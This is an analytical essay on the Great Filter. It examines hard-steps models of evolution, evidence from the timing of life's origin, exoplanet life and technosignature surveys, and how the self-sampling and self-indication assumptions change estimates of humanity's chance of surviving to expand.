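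Complex cells probably began when one simple cell took in another, whose descendants became the mitochondria that now supply energy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe two reasons why this event might have been a fluke. Cells that swallow others today use elaborate machinery found only in complex cells, so it is unclear how the first host did it. The engulfed cell's DNA would then have spread into the host's genes and disrupted its proteins. The host's descendants had to evolve defences, including a nucleus, before the damage wiped out what was probably a tiny population.

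Intelligence is the other main candidate. The biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out that only one of about 50 billion species on Earth had developed it to our level. Carl Sagan replied that many different routes might lead to intelligence, which could make it probable overall even if each route was very unlikely. Counting species can't settle this, because we would see at least one success on our own planet whether intelligence was probable or not.

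*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* proposes only two dominant obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. Genes, for example, carry the instructions for building the machinery that reads them. Evolution therefore has to establish the code and its interpreter together, which the paper argues is difficult and easily disrupted.

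If this proposal is right, Bostrom's ranking needs changing. A Martian microbe with its own genetic code would rule out one of the two great obstacles, and a trilobite would rule out nothing more. Language would then be the only candidate left in our past. The paper supports its proposal with a mathematical analysis of how signalling systems evolve, but the link to the Great Filter is a conjecture, and the paper doesn't estimate how improbable either step is.

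### The argument from timing

In 1983, Carter gave a more general reason to suspect hard steps. Intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are separate processes, so it would be a strange coincidence if they usually took about the same time. If evolution were usually much faster, we would probably have appeared earlier in Earth's history. Carter concluded that evolution is usually much slower, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligent life evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

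With n hard steps, the average time left after the last one is the total habitable time divided by n + 1. Having about one billion of five billion years left suggests four hard steps. But "hard" only means that a step would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable, so the number of hard steps doesn't measure the filter's strength.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned the argument into a Bayesian calculation. They considered up to four steps, which were the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They assumed that each step had a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one was complete, and gave that chance a log-uniform prior over a very wide range. They then compared the model with the dates in the fossil record, accounting for the fact that we could only have observed a planet where every step succeeded in time.

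In one version with all four steps, the probability that an Earth-like planet has less than a 1 in 10^24 chance of completing them rose from 29 to 89 per cent when the fossil dates were included. The probability that the chance is better than one in a hundred fell from 18 to 0.03 per cent. As Hanson's example of the five locks would suggest, the dates can rule out very fast steps but not very slow ones, so the prior determines how far the estimate extends into very small chances.

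Their results allow a rough estimate of what finding microbes would imply. When the steps are life, complex cells and intelligence, there is a 70 per cent probability that their combined chance is below 10^-24. If the origin of life is left out, that probability is 39 per cent. As with the two biologists, Ana and Ben, we can divide the second figure by the first to see how the find would change the odds that q is close to 1 rather than tiny enough to explain the silence by itself. By this estimate, finding microbes on Mars would multiply those odds by about 0.56, a serious reduction that would still leave more than half of them.

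### Perhaps there were no hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge both kinds of evidence that intelligent life required improbable steps in the past. They examine five popular candidates for such steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues suggest explanations other than improbability.

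An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened more often, with the evidence since lost. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba of the genus *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium, much as the ancestor of algae and plants had done more than a billion years earlier. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If they had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have learned that this step had happened twice.

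A step might also happen only once because the first success prevents others. Animals may have filled the available niches so quickly that no rivals could develop. Photosynthesis added so much oxygen to the atmosphere that life could probably no longer start from scratch. Humans may have driven out close relatives with similar minds, such as the Neanderthals.

Mills and colleagues point to oxygen to explain why intelligence appeared so late. The air contained almost none for the first half of Earth's history, and complex cells need at least a little. People need more than half of today's level, and the atmosphere has stayed above that threshold only for about the last 400 million years. Our species appeared less than a tenth of Earth's history after the threshold was passed. The slow build-up of oxygen could therefore have delayed intelligence, whereas Carter had seen no reason for a delay.

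Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. They assumed that one step could not occur until oxygen levels were high, about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land, about 340 million years ago. These assumptions made fast steps much more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still fell on rates that would give an Earth-like planet less than a one in 10^12 chance of producing intelligent life.

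That remainder comes largely from the wide prior. Mills and colleagues have weakened a reason to think the steps were hard, but they haven't shown that any of them was easy, and they say they have not falsified the hard-steps model. A rise in oxygen can explain why complex cells didn't appear earlier, but not how likely they were to appear afterwards.

The build-up of oxygen might also be a hard step. On a planet with a different size or composition, rocks and volcanic gases might use up oxygen as fast as life produced it. Mills and colleagues suggest that on Earth the rise was probably bound to happen eventually once photosynthesis had begun, but they don't know how typical Earth is.

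Mills and colleagues also present their criticism as a problem for the Great Filter, which they say depends on the hard-steps model. That seems too strong, because Hanson infers the filter from the silence, not from fossil dates. If the path from microbes to humans is easy and the silence is real, the improbability must lie either in the origin of life or in our future. Microbes on Mars would then rule out the first, leaving our future, so the news would be worst for someone who accepts Mills and colleagues' argument.

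### Why life's early start can't replace a second example

Finding life on Mars would tell us a lot about r, but we can't learn the same thing from how soon life appeared on Earth. In the rare cases where someone opened all five of Hanson's locks within an hour, the locks that would normally take ten hours and a hundred hours each took about a quarter of an hour, so the times didn't show which lock was harder.

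Mars is like a second room with identical locks, which we visit whether or not anyone succeeded there. Finding its first lock open would therefore be much better evidence that the lock is easy than finding ours open. A lock that takes 100 hours on average has only a 1 per cent chance of opening within an hour, while one that takes a hundredth of an hour on average is almost certain to open in that time.

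The time that the first step took on Earth is still evidence of how common life is, because the step could have happened later. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, found some evidence that life is common, but not enough to rule out that it has begun only once in the universe's history. In a simplified example by Brewer and colleagues, life starts half a billion years after Earth forms. By their formula, the best-fitting rate at which life begins makes that date only 3.3 times as probable as a rate close to zero does. If we also account for when humans appeared, and assume that Earth has ten billion habitable years in total, the factor rises to 7.4.

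The strongest recent claim comes from Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.) He compares a hypothesis on which life usually starts quickly, relative to the time that Earth remains habitable, with one on which it usually starts slowly. Under his main assumptions, the odds in favour of a quick start are at least

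T/(2t),

where T is the total time that Earth can support life and t is the time before the first evidence of life.

Suppose life and intelligence are both slow steps, and we look only at planets where both happen within T. The chance that life starts within the first short interval t is then about 2t/T. If life usually starts quickly, that chance is close to 1. The odds in the formula are the ratio of these two probabilities.

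Kipping takes T as 5.3 billion years, counting from the first oceans 4.4 billion years ago. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of nearly 4 to 1, and possible chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago give about 9 to 1. A 2024 study dated the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) to about 4.2 billion years ago. That date gives odds of 13 to 1, just above the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for "strong" evidence.

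LUCA already resembled modern microbes in its metabolism, had an early immune system and lived among other microbes, according to *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025). Life must therefore have begun before LUCA and, if the date is right, developed remarkably fast. Kipping calculates that an interstellar object hits Earth only about once every 200 million years, so practically every such object would have had to carry life for it to have arrived from outside the solar system in time.

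Kipping notes that the date for LUCA is a recent estimate and may not hold up. He also notes that conditions like Earth's could be extremely rare, so a quick start here would not prove that life is common. The odds also depend on how many hard steps there were. His model has only two, life and intelligence. If life was the first of five hard steps, each would take up less of the available time, and an early start would be less surprising. The same reasoning then gives odds of about 5.6 to 1, and with nine hard steps about 3.4 to 1. An early start is therefore weaker evidence if evolution had many hard steps.

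Even 13 to 1 is modest here. The slow hypothesis covers a chance of life starting of one in a thousand as well as one in 10^20, and the early start counts against both by the same factor of 13. A single independent origin on Mars would count against the smaller chance 10^17 times as strongly as against the larger.

In the four-chance calculation, if we multiply the probability of every value of r above one in ten by 13 relative to the other values, expected q falls by about 4 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for finding microbes on Mars.

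## What planet surveys and empty results would show

Mars is a neighboring planet, so finding life there would be a success at almost the first attempt. Beyond the solar system, astronomers will search dozens of planets and perhaps one day thousands. The implications of finding life there will depend on how many planets they searched before finding it.

### One find among many planets

If each planet has life with chance r, and a telescope detects life that is there with chance d, the chance of at least one detection in n planets is

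1 − (1 − dr)^n.

Suppose that d is 1 and that r is either one in two or one in a thousand. Finding life on the first planet examined would be 500 times as probable under the higher value. Finding it on at least one of 1,000 planets would be practically certain under the higher value but also 63 per cent likely under the lower one, so the Bayes factor is only 1.6. The empty planets are also evidence. If exactly one of the 1,000 had life, r could not be one in two, because about 500 of them should have had it.

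A find in a large survey would still rule out the tiny values of r that could explain the silence. If r were 10^-20, the chance of finding life among 1,000 planets would be 10^-17. One success in 1,000 suggests an r of roughly one in a thousand, which accounts for three of the filter's 22 powers of ten and leaves 19 for the later steps. With independent log-uniform priors down to 10^-100, such a find lowers expected q by 15 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a find on the first planet. With a lower limit of 10^-30, the figures are 40 and 50 per cent. The number of planets searched therefore affects our estimate of how common life is much more than our estimate of our own prospects.

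Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, apply this reasoning to our galaxy. They assume it has ten billion potentially habitable planets, which puts about 3,500 within 100 light years of us. Their main prior for the expected number of planets with detectable life in the galaxy is log-uniform between 10^-5 and 10^8. If a complete search of the 3,500 found life on exactly one, the estimate for the galaxy would be around three million, and the probability of there being more than 100,000 would be above 95 per cent. If astronomers had examined only a handful of planets and one had life, the average estimate would be about 50 million.

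These figures assume that life starts separately on each planet. If life can spread between stars, life on a nearby planet might only mean that we are in an inhabited patch of the galaxy. Balbi and Grimaldi find that a detection would then be much weaker evidence of life elsewhere, especially if life typically spreads over about 1,000 light years.

A larger survey is also more likely to produce a false alarm. If each lifeless planet had a 1 per cent chance of being mistaken for an inhabited one, a search of 50 lifeless planets would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

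Kipping shows that an unknown false-alarm rate could seriously weaken the evidence from a survey. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is given the same weight, even 25 detections on 25 planets would fall short of strong evidence for life, because some common non-biological process could explain them all. Strong evidence would take 12,366 planets, all showing the sign. If astronomers could be sure that the rate was below 90 per cent, 14 planets would be enough, again with the sign on every one.

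Kipping thinks such limits are hard to justify, since the processes that matter may be ones nobody has imagined. That seems too pessimistic for the best-studied signs of life. *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)* (Arney, Parenteau and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for life with a space telescope NASA is planning. It lists known ways a lifeless planet could build up oxygen or methane, and measurements that would reveal them. Both gases together would be very hard to explain without life.

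Kipping's solution is to compare two groups of planets that are equally prone to false alarms but differ in how likely they are to have life. With 12 planets in each group, 40 of the 169 possible results would be strong evidence for life. Such groups are hard to find because planets less suitable for life probably also have different chemistry.

### What an empty survey rules out

Suppose astronomers examine 50 planets and detect no life. If their telescopes would detect life on every planet that has it (d = 1), the chance of this result is (1 − r)^50, where r is the share of planets with life. That chance falls to 5 per cent when r is 5.8 per cent, so they could say with 95 per cent confidence that r is below about 6 per cent. For n planets, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by d × n, so it doubles if telescopes miss half of the planets with life. If d is below about 6 per cent, finding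 no life on 50 planets sets no upper limit on r at that confidence level.

| Planets searched, none with signs of life | Cap on r if d is 1 | Cap if d is 0.5 | Cap if d is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 23% | none |
| 50 | 6% | 12% | 58% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |

Earth's history suggests how low d might be. Suppose that living planets look like Earth at random moments in its past. If a telescope could recognise only an atmosphere like today's, d would be 11 per cent, based on Arney and colleagues' division of Earth's history, and finding no life on 50 planets would cap r at 53 per cent. If the telescope could also recognise the methane-rich air of 4 to 2.5 billion years ago, d would rise to 44 per cent and the cap would fall to 13 per cent.

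Life on Earth would have been harder to detect from afar in the middle of the planet's history. For about a billion years, oxygen may have been as low as a thousandth of its present level, and the only detectable sign of life may have been ozone's absorption of ultraviolet light. Life sealed under ice, as it might be on Enceladus, would probably not be detectable from afar at all.

Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, ask how many planets a survey must search for an empty result to be informative. They use a stricter standard, 99.9 per cent confidence, and compare five priors. With perfect observations, finding no life on about 40 planets would put the upper limit on the share with life at 20 per cent, and finding none on about 80 would lower it to 10 per cent. The Habitable Worlds Observatory might search about 20 planets for oxygen, and an empty result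 would give a limit of 23 per cent. LIFE, a proposed European-led mission, would observe about six planets in its basic design, for a limit of 57 per cent if it found nothing, or 16 with larger mirrors, for a limit of 28 per cent.

These sample sizes are uncertain. According to the review *Are We There Yet?* (2025), astronomers don't agree on how common Earth-like planets are around Sun-like stars, so they can't be sure how many will be close enough to study.

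Angerhausen and colleagues also warn that doubts about individual planets can weaken a survey's results more than a small sample does. If a fifth of the planets that look empty actually have life, the best estimate of the share with life can't fall below 20 per cent, however many planets astronomers examine. But this floor exists only because the assumption already makes life common. If telescopes instead miss a fixed share of whatever life exists, as in the formula above, examining more planets always lowers the cap.

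All of these caps are very loose compared with what the Great Filter requires. An r of 6 per cent accounts for little more than one of the 22 powers of ten. Even if astronomers examined all ten billion potentially habitable planets in our galaxy and found life only on Earth, the cap would be 3 × 10^-10. That is still trillions of times too large to explain the silence by itself, so no survey of our galaxy could establish that the origin of life is the whole filter.

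An empty survey would also do little to change a wide prior. If none of the 3,500 planets within 100 light years had detectable life, the probability that the galaxy has more than 100,000 planets with life would fall from 23 to 11 per cent under Balbi and Grimaldi's formulas.

Finding planets affects the argument even before anyone checks them for life. In 2014, astronomers announced Kepler-186f, the first planet of almost exactly Earth's size found in the zone around a star where water could be liquid. An article in The Conversation argued that the discovery slightly raised the probability of near-term human extinction, because a shortage of suitable planets became a less plausible explanation for why we see no other civilizations. The article is right about the direction, but the effect is tiny, since under the uniform prior even doubling N would lower expected q by only about 1 per cent.

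### Searching for technology as well as life

*Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) proposes searching the same planets for both life and technosignatures, which are observable signs of technology such as industrial gases or waste heat. It estimates how many habitable planets two hypothetical space telescopes, one looking for life and the other for technology, would have to examine to identify each possible outcome with 95 per cent confidence.

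| Planets with life | Living planets with visible technology | Planets needed | Haqq-Misra and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | about 50 | The filter is behind us, or there isn't one |
| Common | Rare | about 100 | The filter is close, either just behind us or just ahead |
| Rare | Common | about 300 | The filter is behind us, at the origin of life |
| Rare | Rare | about 3,000 | Earth may be among the first, and a filter could still lie ahead |

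The last number depends heavily on what "rare" means. The formula gives 3,000 if one planet in ten has life and one in a hundred of those has visible technology. It gives about 30,000 if both shares are one in a hundred.

The formula can also make an empty search look more informative than it is. Haqq-Misra and colleagues consider 60 planets with no signs of life or technology. This caps the share of planets with life at 5 per cent, and they conclude that at most 64 per cent of planets with life have visible technology. The second cap depends on three of the 60 planets having life, but 5 per cent is only an upper limit. If none of the 60 has life, the search has tested no planets with life for technology, and there is no second cap.

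**Both common.** Haqq-Misra and colleagues think this outcome would be cause for celebration, because many other civilisations would have survived the stage we are in. Wilman and colleagues agree, and hope it would counter despair about problems such as climate change. It would be good news about survival, but it would sharply lower estimates of q, as would finding advanced aliens who stay small.

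If surveys find that life is rare but technology is common, Haqq-Misra and colleagues see two possible explanations. Life might develop technology on nearly every planet where it arises but never reach other stars. Or a few civilisations might have settled many planets, in which case we could infer little from the technology about how often life develops it.

Surveys might find neither life nor technology. Wilman and colleagues point out that both might be common but too far away to detect, or might arise at such different times that no two civilisations ever coexist. They conclude that even the most comprehensive search could then find nothing and place no constraint on the filter. This is too strong for life, because an empty survey limits how many nearby planets have detectable life now. It fits technology better, because technology might last for only a small part of a planet's history.

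### Does life without technology point to a late filter?

Wilman and colleagues say that finding signs of life but none of technology would be evidence of a late filter. They reason that if the filter were early, life that had passed it would face no great obstacle afterwards, so astronomers should find technology too.

This works only if the early filter is the origin of life. If it is the step to complex cells, which they describe as the most commonly suggested candidate, we should expect planets with microbes and no technology. Haqq-Misra and colleagues are more careful and say the filter could be behind or ahead of us. But they also propose a simple test, in which the filter is ahead of us if visible technology is rarer among planets with life than life is among all planets. That test has the same flaw, because the filter could be one of the steps from microbes to a civilisation like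 ours, which are in our past.

Technology is also much harder to detect than life. Earth has had life for about four billion years, but has released artificial gases such as chlorofluorocarbons for only about a century. Suppose that every living planet eventually produces a civilisation, and that its technology is detectable for 10,000 years out of four billion. Astronomers who examined 100 living planets would then have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of detecting technology on any of them.

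They would also see life without technology if intelligence almost never evolved. The absence of technology is practically certain with either an early or a late filter, so the Bayes factor between them is very close to 1. Someone who thought a late filter twice as likely as an early one before the search for technology should still think so afterwards.

The search could rule out detectable civilisations that are both common and long-lived. If each of the 100 planets had a one in four chance of having visible technology at the moment, the chance of seeing none would be about 3 in 10 trillion. Losing that possibility would be discouraging for anyone who hopes that civilisations usually survive. Its effect on expected q would, if anything, be slightly favourable. Common civilisations that had lasted for a billion years without filling the sky would imply a tiny q, and the search would have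 shown that they don't exist, or at least not in a form we can detect. (Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention the idea that very old civilisations might blend into their planets so well that we would not recognise their technology.)

A "life only" result would therefore be bad news because of the life detected. Finding that life would lower expected q for the same reason that finding microbes on Mars would, and failing to find technology would not make the news worse.

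Comparing types of inhabited planet might be more useful. Haqq-Misra and colleagues distinguish planets with a thin microbial biosphere, like the early Earth, from planets that life has transformed, as it transformed ours by adding oxygen to the air. If the first type were common and the second rare, the step from one to the other would probably be a major obstacle, and one that life on Earth has already passed. If oxygen-rich planets were common too, that step would look easy, leaving fewer past steps that could be the filter.

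### A lifeless Mars

Bostrom wrote that a sterile Mars would lift his spirits. Verendel and Häggström's model can also be used to calculate how much it should. Finding life multiplies the weight of each possibility by r, while learning that Mars never had life multiplies it by 1 − r.

With the uniform prior and N = 10^22, learning that Mars is lifeless would raise expected q from 0.0383 to 0.0390. Finding life there would lower it to 0.0199. The improvement from finding no life is small because, given the silence, this prior already puts the chance of life on Mars at only 3.8 per cent.

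The two possible changes have to balance. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results must average out to the present value:

0.038 × 0.0199 + 0.962 × 0.0390 = 0.0383.

If our possible later estimates of q, weighted by their probabilities, averaged less than our current estimate, we would expect to become more pessimistic and so should be more pessimistic already. The same reasoning applies to a medical test for a disease that a patient has a 4 per cent chance of having. An accurate test will probably bring slight relief, with a small chance of very bad news. Mars is about 25 times as likely to be lifeless as to have life, so finding life there must lower expected q by about 25 times as much as finding none would raise it.

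With the independent log-uniform prior down to 10^-100, the chance of life on Mars is about 1 in 240, and a lifeless Mars raises expected q by less than a tenth of 1 per cent. An empty survey of 50 planets would raise it a little more. Under the uniform prior, with perfect detection, there is an 83 per cent chance that all 50 are empty, which would raise expected q to 0.042, and a 17 per cent chance that at least one has life, which would lower it to about 0.020. Under the log-uniform prior, 50 empty planets raise expected q by about a third of 1 per cent.

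Even these small gains depend on the search being certain to find any life that had existed. Martian microbes might have lived deep underground or left no trace. If probes had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting past life, finding none would be about half as reassuring.

A barren Mars would mean more to someone who had expected life there. Ben, the imaginary biologist who thinks that evolution usually gets from microbes to intelligence, put the chance that q is sizeable at 35 per cent. Suppose he also believes that Mars must have had life if life starts easily at all. A lifeless Mars would then convince him that life rarely starts, and his figure would rise to 50 per cent. If he instead believes that life would start on only one planet in ten even if it starts easily, his figure would rise to just 36 per cent.

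## How our own existence changes the calculation

The calculations so far have not counted the rise of our own civilisation as evidence about r and s. Philosophers disagree about whether it shows that both are large. If it does, the silence already suggests that q is tiny, and we would learn little more from finding a microbe on Mars.

### One room or ten

A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one person, in room 1. On heads it creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. The rooms look identical from inside, and the numbers are on the outside of the doors. You wake up in one of them. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

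Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, here the people in the rooms. Everyone sees the same thing on waking whichever way the coin landed, so you learn nothing about the coin, and the probability of heads is still one half.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that it implies. If a fair coin toss produces ten such observers on heads and one on tails, the chance of heads is 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent.

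Now you open the door and see that you are in room 1. Under SSA, this was certain if the coin landed tails and had a one in ten chance if it landed heads, so the chance of heads drops to 9 per cent. Under SIA, the odds return to even, because heads and tails each put one person in room 1.

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, explains the difference between SSA and SIA by asking what would have been the case if we did not have our evidence. Under SSA, we would have been some other member of the reference class, whereas under SIA we would not have existed.

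### Leaving our existence out

Bostrom's reply to the objection that life arose here fits the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, our own existence is no evidence about r or s, which is why Verendel and Häggström left it out of their model.

As Bostrom acknowledges, this reasoning depends on the universe being very large. If the 10^22 planets we can observe were the only ones and r × s were 10^-60, there would almost certainly be nobody anywhere, so our existence would rule that value out even under SSA. Such tiny values were the main reason to hope for a large q. With the log-uniform prior down to 10^-100, a new calculation gives an expected q of about 0.0003 in this small universe, compared with 0.0042 in a large one, and finding microbes would roughly halve it.

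Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that, as far as astronomers can tell, space is flat or nearly flat, which suggests that the universe is large or infinite. An infinite universe would be enough for Bostrom's argument, but one only a thousand times bigger than the part we see would hardly help.

### Grace's three worlds

In 2010, Katja Grace showed what happens to the Great Filter under SIA. Hanson's blog post *Very Bad News* presents her argument as a diagram of three possible worlds, each with three planets and three stages of development. In every world, one planet gets all the way to colonising space and the filter stops the other two. The worlds differ only in where it stops them:

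| World | Where the filter acts | Planets that reach our stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before life | 1 |
| 2 | Before intelligence | 1 |
| 3 | Before space colonisation | 3 |

Suppose the three worlds are equally likely at first. We know that we are at the middle stage, and the worlds contain five places at that stage where we could be. Three of the five are in world 3, where the filter is late, so under SIA the chance of a late filter rises from one third to three fifths.

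The example gives each world only three planets for simplicity. If each world had a million planets and one still got through the filter, world 3 would have a million planets at our stage and the other worlds would have one each. A late filter would then be practically certain.

Hanson had particular reason to take this seriously because he had long used SIA to reject the doomsday argument, an older argument in which your place in the order of human births plays the role of the door number in the coin example. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, being this early is more probable if there will only ever be a few hundred billion people than if there will be hundreds of trillions, which implies that humanity will probably end soon. SIA cancels this shift toward a smaller total, just as it returned the odds to even in room 1, because each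 version of the future contains one 60 billionth human.

Our own existence can't cancel Grace's argument, because the possible worlds she compares differ in how many civilisations reach our stage. Hanson accepted her conclusion. He wrote that he would "drastically increase" his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival, and that he was far more eager to improve refuges.

Our existence can favour a late filter even when we account for knowing that we live on Earth. Suppose an early filter lets life arise on only one planet in four, while a late filter lets it arise on all four. Earth's chance of having life, and so of having us, is 25% in the first case and 100% in the second. The blog post *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* objected that we know which planet we live on as well as our stage of development, and there is one Earth whether the filter is early or late, so the number of other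 civilisations seems irrelevant. Its author later withdrew the objection. It compares only the cases where we already exist on Earth, which leaves out the evidence in dispute.

### What microbes would add under SIA

SIA is easy to add to Verendel and Häggström's model. For a fixed number of planets, the number of civilisations at our stage is proportional to r × s, so SIA multiplies the weight of each possibility by r × s. They use the same factor for the discovery of a civilisation like ours on a single planet that someone happened to examine. Under SIA, our own existence is therefore as bad a sign as that discovery would be without SIA.

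A new calculation with N = 10^22 and log-uniform priors down to 10^-100 gives the following results. The last column is the chance, given the silence, that a planet such as Mars has had life of its own.

| Treatment of our existence | Expected q after the silence | Expected q after the silence and microbes | Chance of life on Mars before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.0042 | 0.0035 | 0.4% |
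| SIA | 7 × 10^-22 | 6 × 10^-23 | 50% |

In the cube, where r is 10^-a, s is 10^-b and q is 10^-c, the extra weight eliminates nearly everything except the edge where a and b are both close to 0. On that edge, c must account for all 22 powers of ten.

Under SIA, humanity's prospects therefore already look hopeless, whether or not we find microbes. Finding them would divide expected q by about 13, a much larger proportional fall than the 18 per cent without SIA, but expected q is almost zero to begin with. A lifeless Mars would double it, but only to about 1.4 × 10^-21.

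These numbers are so extreme partly because the prior allows q to be as small as 10^-100. If q can't be below 10^-7, expected q under SIA is about 1.9 × 10^-6 after updating on the silence and 1.6 × 10^-6 after finding microbes. Without SIA, the same limit gave 0.062 and 0.060. With either limit, SIA shifts the estimate of q towards the smallest values to which the prior gives non-negligible probability.

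*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) gives a simple rule for this effect. If we are uncertain enough about how often civilisations like ours arise, SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. This is because a universe can hold only so many expanding civilisations before they leave no room for newcomers like us. If q is ten times smaller, ten times as many civilisations can reach our stage before that happens, so SIA gives that universe ten times the weight.

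Olson and Ord show why SIA gives little reason to hope that a low q only means that civilisations prefer to stay at home. If q is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving long enough to expand and then choosing to do so, SIA favours low values of each one separately. For example, if someone gives even odds to a survival chance of 90 per cent and one of 10 per cent, SIA makes the lower figure nine times as probable as the higher one, and the average chance of survival falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

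This holds for any danger that all civilisations must face, however the others turn out. Our beliefs about q would return to the original prior only if humanity began to expand through the universe, and by then we would no longer need them to judge our own chances.

### Do the other rules agree?

In her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) compares SIA with SSA and full non-indexical conditioning. She finds that all three can imply a greater risk of extinction than people would otherwise estimate, though SSA gives a different result in some cases.

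The effect of SSA depends on the reference class. As Grace explains in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a class that includes our successors makes a large future filter more probable by the doomsday argument, since our own stage makes up more of the class if we have fewer successors. A class that includes earlier creatures makes the steps between them and us look easier, because hard steps would leave most of the class at an earlier stage. If the class contains only civilisations at our own stage, neither effect arises, and Bostrom's answer for a large universe applies.

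Grace concludes that we can raise our estimate of the future filter without settling which rule is right. That seems too strong, because the conclusion depends on a choice of reference class that nobody knows how to justify. The Center on Long-Term Risk's model of expanding civilisations gives very different results under the two rules. Under SIA, many such civilisations will almost certainly appear in the region that a signal from Earth could ever reach. Under one version of SSA, the model gives about 85 per cent confidence that none will. If we are that isolated, an early filter could explain it.

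Neal (2006) introduced full non-indexical conditioning in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. "Indexical" information tells you which observer you are. Neal proposes that you use everything you remember, down to your kindergarten teacher's name, but only as evidence that *someone* in the universe has exactly those memories. If each suitable planet has the same tiny chance of producing such a person, the chance that one exists is proportional to the number of suitable planets. The result is usually the same as under SIA, and you don't have to choose a reference class.

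Neal applied this reasoning to the absence of alien contact, using a model in which other species might already have colonised Earth or contacted us. If intelligent species evolve more easily, a person with your memories is more likely to arise, but another species is also more likely to have reached Earth first. These effects balance best when the expected number of other species that have interfered is about one, so it is unsurprising that we see none.

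The model also makes the future look slightly worse. In one example, Neal considers one factor that affects whether civilisations spread, such as avoiding self-destruction. Its average value is 0.111 before accounting for our existence and falls to between 0.097 and 0.089 afterwards, depending on how easily other species could have reached us.

This is much less extreme than a q of 10^-21, but it follows from nearly the same rule. Dividing Neal's prior for that factor by the factor, as Olson and Ord do with q, gives an average of 0.090. The effect is small because Neal's prior allowed the factor to vary only about sixfold. How pessimistic SIA makes someone therefore depends mostly on whether they already took a very small q seriously.

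Neal's method has a problem if the universe is infinite. Someone with exactly your memories would then be certain to exist somewhere, however rare life was, so that person's existence would not be evidence about how rare life is. Neal provisionally ignores infinity, on the grounds that it probably makes no difference to questions about our own neighbourhood. His method therefore relies on a finite universe, while Bostrom's argument works best in an infinite one.

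### How common civilisations would be

SIA favours universes with many civilisations, while the silence limits how many of them can have spread. Together they give a narrow estimate of how often expanding civilisations appear. Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, reports Lukas Finnveden's 2019 estimate of around 100 civilisations in a volume about the size of the observable universe. They would be just far enough apart not to have seen or reached one another yet.

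Turchin objects that this identifies where observers are most crowded, when we should ask where most of them are. Hong Kong is densely populated, but most people live elsewhere. The objection is fair if crowded regions are rare, but it loses its force if the prior already reflects their rarity, because multiplying that prior by the number of observers in each region gives the total.

The estimate is of how many civilisations expand, which depends on the product of r, s and q. It would be much the same whether q were one in ten or one in a million, since r × s could be smaller or larger to compensate. A universe with many expanding civilisations can therefore still have a severe late filter. In the best-fitting of a million worlds that the Center on Long-Term Risk simulated, about 7,000 civilisations expand in each volume the size of the observable universe, but they are only 2.5 per cent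 of those that reach our stage.

SIA also makes predictions that astronomers could test. Olson calculates that the chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible to us is 1 − v³, where v is its expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The chance is 87.5 per cent at half the speed of light and 27 per cent at nine tenths.

Slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours to appear, so SIA strongly favours it before any astronomical observations. Olson and Ord give the example of someone who starts with even odds between a top practical speed of a tenth of the speed of light and one of nine tenths, and who under SIA should become 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed. They call this a near-term test of SIA. If spacecraft much faster than a tenth of the speed of light began to look practical, that would count against SIA, and so against the extra pessimism about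 our survival.

The test may already have lost most of its power, because slow civilisations would be easy to see before they arrived, and astronomers have seen none. Olson and Ord leave open what share of them existing observations would have revealed, but under their formula, the 99.9 per cent falls to 63 per cent if astronomers would have noticed even half. A failed starship project would be even less informative, because fast spaceflight is difficult enough to explain the failure without SIA.

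### If life can spread between stars

Turchin uses SIA to argue that life probably travels from star to star. Imagine two galaxies in which life has begun only once. In one, life can't leave its planetary system, so a single planet has life. In the other, rocks and comets carry it to all ten billion habitable planets. If planets with life are equally likely to produce observers in both galaxies, the second will have ten billion times as many observers. Under SIA, we should expect to be in a galaxy like the second, unless the conditions that let life spread are rarer than about one in ten billion.

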